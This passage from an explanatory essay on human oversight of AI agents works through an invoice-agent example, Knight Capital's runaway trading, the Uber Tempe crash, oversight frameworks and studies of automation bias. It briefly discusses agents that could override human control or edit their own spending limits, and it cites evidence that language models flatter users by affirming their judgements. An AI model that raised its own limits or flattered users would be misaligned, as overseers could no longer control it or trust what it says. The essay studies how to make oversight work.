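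Knight's program split each customer's order into smaller orders for the exchanges. Its servers still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012, a Knight technician installing new code missed one of the program's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The new code reused a setting that used to switch on Power Peg. On 1 August, customers' orders with that setting reached the missed server and started Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it.

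The program made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Staff had several chances to notice the problem. At about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system began sending them emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. It sent 97, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, raised no automatic alarm, could not block orders and fell behind when trading was heavy.

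The technology team then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and Power Peg started on those as well. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for staff to follow in such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The figures support Wiener's point. If the unwanted positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have reached $2 million within the first second. No one watching a screen could have enforced that limit, but a program that rejected further orders could have. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. The previous October, it had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly traded on test data. It had responded with changes aimed at that fault.

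Knight's program was not an AI agent, since people had written all its instructions and it did not choose its own means of pursuing a goal. The case shows that firms also need to control what they delegate to conventional software when it can commit their money faster than people can react. It is weaker evidence about an agent's unforeseen choices, because the failure came from old code and careless installation.

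Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under an American rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets (SEC, 2013). European Union rules specify the power to stop in more detail. Since January 2018, they have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. A firm's compliance staff must have access to this "kill functionality" or be in constant contact with someone who does. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

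The duty would have given Knight's staff a clear action to take, but it would not have undone the trades already made, and at 1,500 trades a second even a prompt decision would have come late. It therefore helps that the EU rules also require automatic limits. One of these disables a trading strategy after a set number of repeated executions and keeps it off until a designated employee turns it back on.

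### The comparison with employees

A manager might reply that this is rather ordinary. Firms have always relied on people who decide how to do their own work, and they control them with budgets, signing limits, reports and the power to dismiss. Lawyers have a developed theory of the relationship between a principal and an agent who acts on the principal's behalf, and Smith notes that a lawyer may think of an automated vehicle in those terms.

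Limited evidence suggests that the skills carry over. Anthropic found that, among coding sessions that changed code, users in management occupations had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software engineers. This may be because managers have practice directing others. But the measure also counts a user's explicit confirmation as evidence of success, and managers may be more inclined to give it.

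The comparison weakens when something goes wrong. A clerk who misunderstands a form makes mistakes only as fast as they can work, and a colleague may understand it correctly. Copies of one agent tend to share the same misunderstanding and can apply it to thousands of invoices within hours. A clerk who knowingly pays a forger also risks dismissal or prosecution, but an agent has no career or liberty to lose, so penalties have to deter the people who deploy it. An employee also learns unstated priorities that a manager must write out for an agent, as Baum and colleagues argued about a new secretary.

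The agent is easier to control than a clerk in some ways. The wholesaler can give a copy of the agent the same invoice a hundred times to see whether its answers vary, which it couldn't reasonably ask of a clerk. It can also record every step the agent takes and remove any of its tools without notice. Nyholm argues that complete control over another person is wrong but control over a mere tool is usually good, though he has doubts about robots that closely resemble people. The manager can therefore borrow signing limits and reports from personnel management and make them much stricter, but shouldn't give the agent the trust that a good clerk earns over years.

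### How experienced users supervise agents

Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's autonomy study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for newer users.

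Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. People who approve each action rarely need to interrupt, while people who let the agent run step in when it goes wrong. In the terms used here, users who move from the first method to the second exchange some operative control for control of delegation. But turning on automatic approval only gives up operative control. Unless users also restrict the agent's tools or spending, they have no more control over the delegation than before.

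The higher interruption rate is only modest evidence of vigilance among experienced users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) comments that they don't intervene much more often, and they still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted. Many interruptions also aren't corrections. In a sample covering users in general, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more intervention from anybody.

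The agent also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These pauses help, but a firm can't rely on them alone, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may not ask.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes, since this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its data, from late 2025 and early 2026, record what users did but don't measure how many harmful actions they prevented. The company also concedes that users may change their method of oversight more slowly, or differently, where checking an agent's output takes the same expertise as producing it.

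### Can advanced AI remain a tool?

Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without technical breakthroughs or drastic new policies. They expect AI systems' capabilities to keep growing, but they distinguish these from the power to change the world, which people can withhold. To limit that power, they would use methods that other fields have tested. Under the rule of least privilege, for example, the invoice agent could read delivery records but not alter them. A circuit breaker could stop all payments once the day's total passed a threshold. The wholesaler could also make payments reversible by holding each one for a few hours before sending it to the bank.

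Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to provide much of the pressure to control AI, because badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. They want regulation to support that pressure. Knight Capital fits this view poorly. Its owners had strong financial reasons to prevent a runaway program, and a regulation already required controls, but the firm put automatic limits on only part of its trading. Knight faced the market consequences only after the program's 45-minute run had ended. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism also depends on a forecast that AI will not become much more capable than people who use AI.

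Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. Such an agent could override human control, and the researchers find no clear benefit that would justify the risk. They accept semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control. They reached these conclusions by drawing 14 values, such as safety, privacy and efficiency, from a review of research, product descriptions and surveys, and considering how more autonomy would affect each.

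Their general claim is that risk rises as people give up control. That seems right for a given task, but across different tasks the stakes can matter more than the degree of control. Anthropic used an AI model to rate agents' actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Automated checks on the health of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and only 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These ratings are rough, and some of the actions may have been simulated, but they suggest that a firm should look at what an agent can damage before asking how independent it is.

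Critics of the "normal technology" view think its supporters take too much comfort from the slow spread of AI. The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. Another critic agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about the economy so far but feared new dangers in cybersecurity and biology. In their 2026 reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they set out the costs of restricting what companies may release, and favour making society more resilient instead.

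For an ordinary firm, the two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Mitchell and colleagues also want reliable overrides and clear boundaries, and Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that letting AI complete larger tasks from end to end makes it harder to understand and control. In practice, the phrase "beyond limits set in advance" matters most. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, so a ban on doing so without that qualification would cover much of what software firms now use. Whether such an agent counts as fully autonomous depends on whether its code can change those limits.

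The wholesaler can settle this for its own agent, provided it could still withdraw the agent and keep operating. If the bank enforces the $50,000 daily limit on its own computers, and only the manager can change it, no program that the agent writes on the wholesaler's machines should be able to raise it. If the limit is in a settings file that the agent can edit, the manager does not control it, because the agent can raise it.

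## What an overseer needs in order to be effective and answerable

Even an invoice agent that cannot raise its own limits can send $4,900 to the wrong account, and the wholesaler relies on its two reviewers to stop it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. In their account, a person can reliably prevent a harm only if some available action would prevent it (causal power), and the person knows this (epistemic access), can carry the action out (self-control) and wants to (fitting intentions).

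### Four ways to lose one payment

Suppose the agent has relied on a forged letter about a supplier's change of bank and queued a $4,900 payment to the fraudster's account. The payment appears on a reviewer's screen at 11:40 and goes to the bank at noon.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Suppose the reviewer recognises the forgery and clicks "hold", but since the last update the payment program has received that instruction only after the noon run, so the money is sent anyway. Sterz and colleagues call such a control a pseudo-option. Other examples are a broken stop button and any action that the rest of the organisation ignores by default. The reviewer would still have causal power if she could phone the bank and get the transfer stopped, because the condition covers the system's effects as well as the software.

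Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would achieve. This time the hold button works, but the screen shows only the supplier's name and the amount, both correct, so the reviewer has no reason to hold the payment. She could hold payments at random, but a random 60 of the day's 2,000 decisions would include, on average, only 0.6 of the 20 wrong ones.

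Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available actions and follow through. A reviewer with a working button and screen could still lack it if she is 16 hours into a double shift. She reads the warning and decides to hold the payment, but falls asleep before she can. The example is contrived because people who lose self-control usually lose epistemic access too. A reviewer whose mind has wandered doesn't see the warning. Sterz and colleagues accept this overlap. They also count dull work as a cause of lost self-control. If a normal person could not help drifting off, the oversight is ineffective however willing the reviewer is.

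An overseer with fitting intentions aims to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Suppose the reviewer is alert, sees that the letter is forged and can stop the payment. She lets it through anyway because her bonus depends on how many invoices clear by noon and every hold requires a written report. Sterz and colleagues warn that a duty to report each override may discourage people from overriding. The intention need not be noble. If the firm paid her for each fraud she caught, she might hold the payment purely for the money, and the supplier would be no worse off.

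Oversight of this payment fails in all four versions unless luck or another person intervenes. The versions differ over blame, however. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are together enough for moral responsibility, which gives them a formula:

effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

Only the reviewer with the bonus had the power, knowledge and self-control to stop the payment, so only she is morally responsible for not stopping it. The tired reviewer may be responsible for taking the second shift, if she was free to refuse it. The researchers do not offer the formula as a legal test, because legal definitions of responsibility vary too much.

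The account leaves competence out of its four conditions because competence works through them. A competent reviewer is more likely to know what to do and to do it successfully. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the job. A factory robot may need a stop button, while a university admissions officer may only need to be able to disregard the software's recommendation and report the fault. This makes the account adaptable, but a firm can't use it to determine how much knowledge or power its overseers need.

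### Monitoring, intervening and three grades of success

Gaube and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, turn these conditions into a framework for organisations. They allow for oversight shared among several people and judge it by the harm that follows, whereas the four conditions describe one person's position. The wholesaler could use its losses to judge whether oversight works, and the four conditions to help explain any failure.

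The framework separates the task from its oversight. At the wholesaler, the task layer consists of the agent, the staff who work with it and the rules for paying suppliers. The oversight layer consists of the reviewers, their tools and the time they have. Overseers monitor the task, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, then watch the effect and repeat the process, much as a reactor operator does.

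Gaube and colleagues further divide oversight into the real-time, systemic and compliance layers described earlier for a hospital. A reviewer who holds the forged payment provides real-time oversight. A technician who notices that duplicate payments have doubled since an update, and corrects the settings, provides systemic oversight. An auditor who finds that nobody calls suppliers about new bank accounts, although the firm's insurance policy requires it, provides compliance oversight.

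Successful monitoring has three preconditions:

- **Availability:** the old and new account numbers must both be on the screen before noon.
- **Detection:** the reviewer must notice the change among all the other details.
- **Interpretation:** she must recognise that a new account and an urgent letter may mean fraud.

The distinction is useful because the firm can solve the first problem with better data and the second with an alert, but the third requires training and feedback on past cases.

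To intervene, an overseer must be capable of acting, which takes permission, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and coordination with colleagues. The action must also be feasible, meaning that it is available and makes sense in the circumstances. For example, a reviewer who can only pause the whole agent may have no sensible way to stop one payment.

The framework has three levels of success, each harder to reach than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, for example when the agent passes on an invoice it cannot match. Error detection is harder because the agent gives no such signal, and the reviewer must find the forged payment among others that look the same. Synergy requires overseers to correct the system's mistakes and leave its good decisions unchanged, well enough that people and system together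 do better than either would alone.

Say the agent makes 20 errors a day, and the reviewers correct 12 of them but also reverse 15 sound decisions. The day then ends with more errors than the agent would have made by itself:

20 − 12 + 15 = 23

If the reviewers reverse only 3 sound decisions, the total falls to 11. That is synergy, provided clerks working without the agent would make more than 11. A firm that counted only the errors its reviewers caught would give them the same score of 12 in both cases. (The sum treats all errors alike, though a reviewer who stops one large fraud may justify several needless delays.)

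### Several overseers and no owner

Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework by filling in a template for four uses of AI, including hiring. They wrote these examples themselves rather than observing firms. In the hiring example, software transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's fit for the job from 0 to 100%. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores.

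A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to interview in person, and oversees the scoring in real time with a tool that warns of poor sound and faulty transcripts. A technician looks for shifts in the scores of different groups. Compliance officers judge whether the problems others report concern fairness.

Writing down these roles revealed a risk of diffusion of responsibility, in which each overseer may leave a problem to another. Gaube and colleagues mention two formally designated overseers, but their completed template lists three roles. This discrepancy illustrates how unclear such arrangements can be. The template also leaves intervention to each overseer's discretion, without specifying how bad a transcript must be to warrant action.

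When an applicant has a strong accent and a cheap microphone, the manager may see the warning but assume the technician has allowed for it. The technician may see nothing odd in the week's averages, and the compliance officer may be waiting for a report. All three may be alert, well-meaning and able to act, but none of them knows what the others are doing. This is a failure of epistemic access that none of them can fix by trying harder at their own job.

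Conditions on one person are not enough, because they also apply only to a particular risk. A reviewer may be able to catch a forged payment in any invoice she opens, but still miss one because she has no time to open them all.

The hiring manager also faces a conflict, because she must fill jobs quickly and question the tool that helps her do so. Sterz and colleagues point out that making a shortlist fairer may mean inviting people who appear less suitable, which conflicts with a manager's duty to choose the best. Baum and Laux (2026) analyse such double roles in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* and hold that an overseer is on the loop, supervising the process, rather than in the loop, carrying out one of its steps. A clerk whose click releases each payment is part of the payment process, and the click does not make her its overseer.

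One person may hold both roles, but Baum and Laux warn that she loses some of the distance needed for criticism. They suggest adding an independent person at the systemic or compliance layer, and designing software to show where the overseer's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. For example, an auditor with no target for clearing invoices could recheck 50 of the reviewer's approvals each week. This would help only if the auditor formed an opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation.

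### Distrust and working relationships

The legal scholar Melanie Fink groups the AI Act's oversight requirements under the overseer's authority, comprehension and environment, according to Universiteit Leiden (2026). Sterz and colleagues treat the environment as something that helps or hinders their four conditions, rather than as a fifth. Someone other than the overseer controls most of that environment.

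Laux proposes organising that environment around "institutionalised distrust", an idea borrowed from democratic theory, in which elections, courts and divided powers make a government more trustworthy because they assume that officials may fail. Because overseers may also be incompetent or have bad incentives, he proposes six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited powers for each institution, accountability to people who can challenge decisions, and transparency about how the oversight works. He designed them mainly for public bodies, but several suit a firm.

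To justify relying on its reviewers, the wholesaler could plant 50 false invoices among the real ones and count how many the reviewers stop. In a 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Laux contrasts testing overseers with handing them two sheets of instructions and ticking a box. He concedes that testing is slower and more expensive, so firms may prefer to just give instructions.

Periodical mandates would mean changing the outside auditor every few years, since one who hopes for repeat business may go easy on the client. But each new auditor has to learn the system, so rotation can reduce competence, as Laux acknowledges. Collective decisions, such as requiring two signatures on large payments, make it harder for one corrupt reviewer to steal. But Laux considers two people too few to gain much from pooling their judgements, and the hiring example suggests that each may rely on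 the other. The wholesaler could reduce that risk by giving them different jobs, with one telephoning the supplier and the other checking the delivery.

Isabella Banks's *Humans-around-the-loop* (2026) draws on organisational research which found that expertise in radiology, policing, financial trading and law develops through interactions between people. If so, a reviewer's ability to oversee an agent also depends on her relationships with colleagues, the software's developers and the people her decisions affect. A reviewer who knows a supplier's bookkeeper can settle a doubtful change of bank account with a short call. If she tells a developer that forged letterheads fool the agent, the developer may be able to fix the problem for every customer.

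Banks expects AI to weaken relationships among colleagues, because a confident answer on a screen gives people less reason to ask each other. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did. That finding makes her concern plausible, but it doesn't show that overseers consult each other less or miss more errors as a result.

The two approaches can conflict, because rotating people breaks up the relationships through which they learn. The wholesaler should probably rotate its auditors and keep its reviewers in place. A reviewer on good terms with a supplier may spot a forged letter sooner, but she may also be too ready to approve an inflated bill from that supplier, so the auditor should be someone the supplier doesn't know.

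### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

The responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible for a harm, takes its name from a 2004 article by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because the maker or operator can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning in use may behave in ways that neither can predict. Matthias argued that blaming either of them would then be unjust, and the machine cannot take the blame.

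Suppose the invoice agent keeps learning, and a year of approvals trains it to treat every letter from one supplier as genuine. No programmer wrote that rule and no reviewer knows about it. If the agent then makes a payment because of a forged letter from that supplier, the reviewers lack the knowledge they would need to be responsible for it. But the manager who let a learning system pay bills knew, or should have known, that its behaviour might change. She can be responsible for taking that risk even if she didn't foresee the particular payment, but only if she could have understood the risk when she took it.

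The researcher Madeleine Elish described a different danger in 2019, the moral crumple zone. Laux explains in the podcast that a person takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. He mentions two Boeing crashes in which people first blamed the pilots, before it became clear that an automated system had kept pushing the plane's nose down.

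A person in a moral crumple zone takes blame that they do not deserve or that others should share. A responsibility gap can put someone in that position. If the wholesaler's managers cannot say who is responsible for the forged payment, they may blame the reviewer whose name is on the screen.

### An experiment on feeling responsible

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how people's sense of responsibility changes when software narrows their choices. They analysed answers from 274 participants recruited online. Each participant watched ten short videos in which an autonomous delivery drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather, and needed a human decision. The participant then had up to seven seconds to select one of six suggested actions or reject them all.

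A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. For the first nine videos, the available actions always included the correct one. For the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would have an accident to judge. They then rated statements about the accident on a seven-point scale.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those in every other group. They also felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Participants with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly from one another. The groups did not differ in how responsible they held the system's developer. Whether they differed in how responsible they held the AI system itself is less clear, because the paper's abstract reports no change but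 its detailed results include a difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

The one-action group also made more accurate decisions than the others, as expected when the software leaves only the right answer. Reducing six actions to two did not significantly improve accuracy. In this task, safety improved only when people had no choice left, and they also felt less responsible.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. In the last video, however, no available action could have prevented the crash, so by Sterz and colleagues' definition nobody had causal power over it. Yet participants with two useless buttons felt about as responsible as those with six. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on whether they appeared to have a choice, rather than whether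 they could change the outcome. A firm could exploit this by giving its reviewers a second button that does nothing. Faas and colleagues recognize that firms may be tempted to do this, and agree with Sterz and colleagues that oversight based on such pseudo-choices is not effective.

The participants were not professional overseers, and no real drone could crash. The experiment also measured moral responsibility with a single statement, "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", which some participants may have taken to be about causation. The results are reasonable evidence about how responsible people feel, but they can't establish actual responsibility.

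### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car. Uber paid her to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

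The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and did not predict her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that it could not avoid a collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to soften an unavoidable crash, so it then depended on the operator to intervene. Vasquez had looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

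According to the NTSB, Vasquez was looking towards her personal phone, which was streaming a television show. Investigators found that an attentive operator would have had a clear view of Herzberg from 350 feet away and would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. They ruled out fatigue and intoxication. Vasquez had working controls and had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's training had covered people crossing outside crosswalks. Of the four conditions, she clearly had causal power, and she would have had the knowledge she needed if she had been watching the road.

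The NTSB also found that Uber had made a lapse more likely and more dangerous. In autumn 2017, the company replaced its two-person crews with single operators, who had to watch the road and label events on a tablet. It disabled the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking during self-driving tests without fully replacing them. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the videos. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez, who received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

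The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency among the contributing factors. The agency investigates accidents to prevent others and does not assign blame, so these findings are not a verdict on guilt.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program on her work phone while the show played on another phone. If she was reading a work message, the distraction would be partly Uber's doing. Her lawyers also argued that Uber should share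 the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee.

### When a distracted overseer is at fault

The term "moral crumple zone" does not fully describe Vasquez's case, because putting on a television show is a choice in a way that a mind drifting during a long, uneventful watch is not. The NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. That helps explain why operators give in to temptation, and why an employer should expect some of them to, but it does not show that they could not resist.

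Two comparisons help separate the overseer's fault from the organisation's. If an alert and competent person in the same position would probably have prevented the harm, the overseer may be at fault. If the same distracted person would probably have done less harm in a better-run organisation, the organisation may be at fault. The NTSB's findings on the Tempe crash directly support the view that an alert operator would probably have prevented it. They also make it plausible that a better-run organisation would have reduced the harm, since a second operator and working emergency brakes would each have added protection.

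An overseer and her employer are both at fault when she had a fair chance to do the job and chose not to, and the employer could have foreseen such failures and did too little about them. On Sterz and colleagues' account, several people can be responsible for the same risk, so neither Vasquez nor Uber is excused by the other's failings. An overseer can be guilty and still be a crumple zone if she alone is punished for a failure she shared with her employer.

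In other cases only one of the claims is true. If the wholesaler gives a reviewer four seconds per invoice and a hold button that does nothing, she is not at fault for the forged payment, whatever her contract says. If it gives her enough time, good tools and regular checks, and she lets the payment through as a favour to a friend, the fault is almost entirely hers. It is harder to judge a reviewer who is watching football on her phone at 11:40 in a job that gives her nothing to do for hours. If her manager knows that the other reviewer does the same, and the manager has done nothing about it, the reviewer is to blame for watching the match and the manager for not changing the job.

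## How well people detect a machine's errors

A reviewer who watches the screen all morning can still miss a forged invoice. She has to find the AI agent's 20 wrong decisions among the 2,000 it makes each day, and most of the wrong ones look sound. Psychologists analyse such tasks with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well a person can tell wrong decisions from sound ones and how readily they object.

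### Hits and false alarms

Suppose the wholesaler tests two teams of reviewers on the same 2,000 decisions. A team's hit rate, H, is the share of wrong decisions it flags. Its false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct decisions it flags.

| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (H) | 60% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 5% | 0.8% |
| Wrong decisions caught, of 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Sound decisions flagged, of 1,980 | 99 | about 16 |
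| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The first team catches twice as many errors, so a manager might conclude that it is better at seeing them. The last two rows show that it isn't. They come from these formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. For the first team, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(5%) is −1.64, a difference of about 1.9. For the second, z(30%) is −0.52 and z(0.8%) is −2.41, a difference of also about 1.9.

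*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes sensitivity (d′) as how different flawed and sound work look to an overseer, and the criterion (c) as where the overseer draws the line between them. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 would flag wrong and sound decisions equally often. A reviewer with a high c wants strong evidence before objecting. The second team is therefore less willing to object, though no less able to spot flaws. Lessons in spotting forged letters would not address this reluctance, but it might help if the manager stopped complaining about false alarms.

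Which criterion is better depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm. The first team catches six more errors a day but raises about 83 more false alarms, so its criterion is better if one missed error is worse than about 14 false alarms.

Simpler measures can mislead. By overall accuracy, a clerk who approves everything is the best reviewer, misjudging only 20 decisions a day, compared with about 30 for the second team and 107 for the first. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that counting only the errors caught has the opposite effect and favors suspicious reviewers.

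Real reviewers may catch fewer errors than the first team does. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. Without the physicians' false-alarm rate, it's unclear whether they failed to see the other errors or hesitated to object.

### Automation bias and anchoring

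Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a reviewer approves a fraudster's bank account because an AI agent marked it as valid. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem the machine did not flag, such as a duplicate invoice.

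The bias can affect either sensitivity or the criterion. A reviewer loses sensitivity if she stops opening the delivery records, and she raises her criterion if she still opens them but starts requiring proof before she contradicts the agent. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that an AI recommendation can change what an analyst accepts as sufficient evidence, even if overall performance stays the same.

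*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists were far less accurate when given wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because they also include the loss of help from correct ones. But they show that experience reduces the problem without removing it.

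Other studies find much less automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, measured a rate of about 7% for the purest form, in which the system led people into errors they would probably not have made alone. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts doing tasks from their own work, while five of the nine recruited online workers, who had little reason to check carefully. The survey's explanation is plausible, but the mammogram study is an exception, since its participants were radiologists reading mammograms.

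People can also rely on a machine too little. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgement, the person rejected its answer 80% of the time if it was wrong, but also 66% of the time if it was right. These rates work out at a d′ of about 0.4, which means people were poor at telling wrong advice from correct advice.

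Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one has in mind, may account for much of the disagreement between these studies. If an agent proposes a credit of $4,000 for damaged goods, a reviewer who would have calculated $3,000 on her own may settle on $3,800. The radiologists read each mammogram with a suggestion already in front of them, and many went along with it. The people Berger and colleagues studied already had their own answers, and most kept them. The pathologists were also reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the system was right.

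### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People miss more errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. The students knew what share of the images was cancerous. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms, as one would expect if they had become more willing to call a cell cancerous.

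Some of this reluctance is sensible. If only one invoice in 100 is wrong, a slightly odd one is probably correct. The reluctance becomes a problem when a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, as with a cancerous cell or a large payment to a fraudster.

Adding reviewers can make matters worse. At 10% prevalence, majority votes of seven students missed cancerous cells more often than individual students did. The arithmetic for three reviewers shows why. If each of them independently catches an error with probability *p*, the chance that at least two catch it is:

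p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three reviewers each catch 30% of errors, a majority vote catches about 22%, fewer than one reviewer alone. The wholesaler could instead hold a payment if any of the three objects. They would catch 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of errors. If each had a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, they would also flag about 47 sound decisions a day, compared with 16 for one reviewer. In practice the gain would be smaller, because reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

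Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on a commercial platform for labelling medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images to be labelled. Images with known answers were mixed in to give people feedback. When 20% of the feedback images were also cancerous, people missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms, which made the two kinds of error more balanced.

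Asking people for a probability rather than a yes or no also helped, because the researchers could then use the images with known answers to correct systematic underestimates. After this correction, the average of nine people's estimates missed only about 9% of cancerous cells, with a false alarm rate of about 3%.

A firm could use either method with its reviewers, for example by showing them past frauds more often than frauds occur. But the participants judged cells rather than checking an AI's decisions, and even 20% is 20 times the wholesaler's error rate. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size at an error rate of 1%.

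### People and AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23).

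The average conceals a sharp division. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

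Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. In tasks with a fixed set of options, the kind of choice an invoice reviewer makes, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). In tasks such as writing, they did better on average (*g* = 0.19), but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

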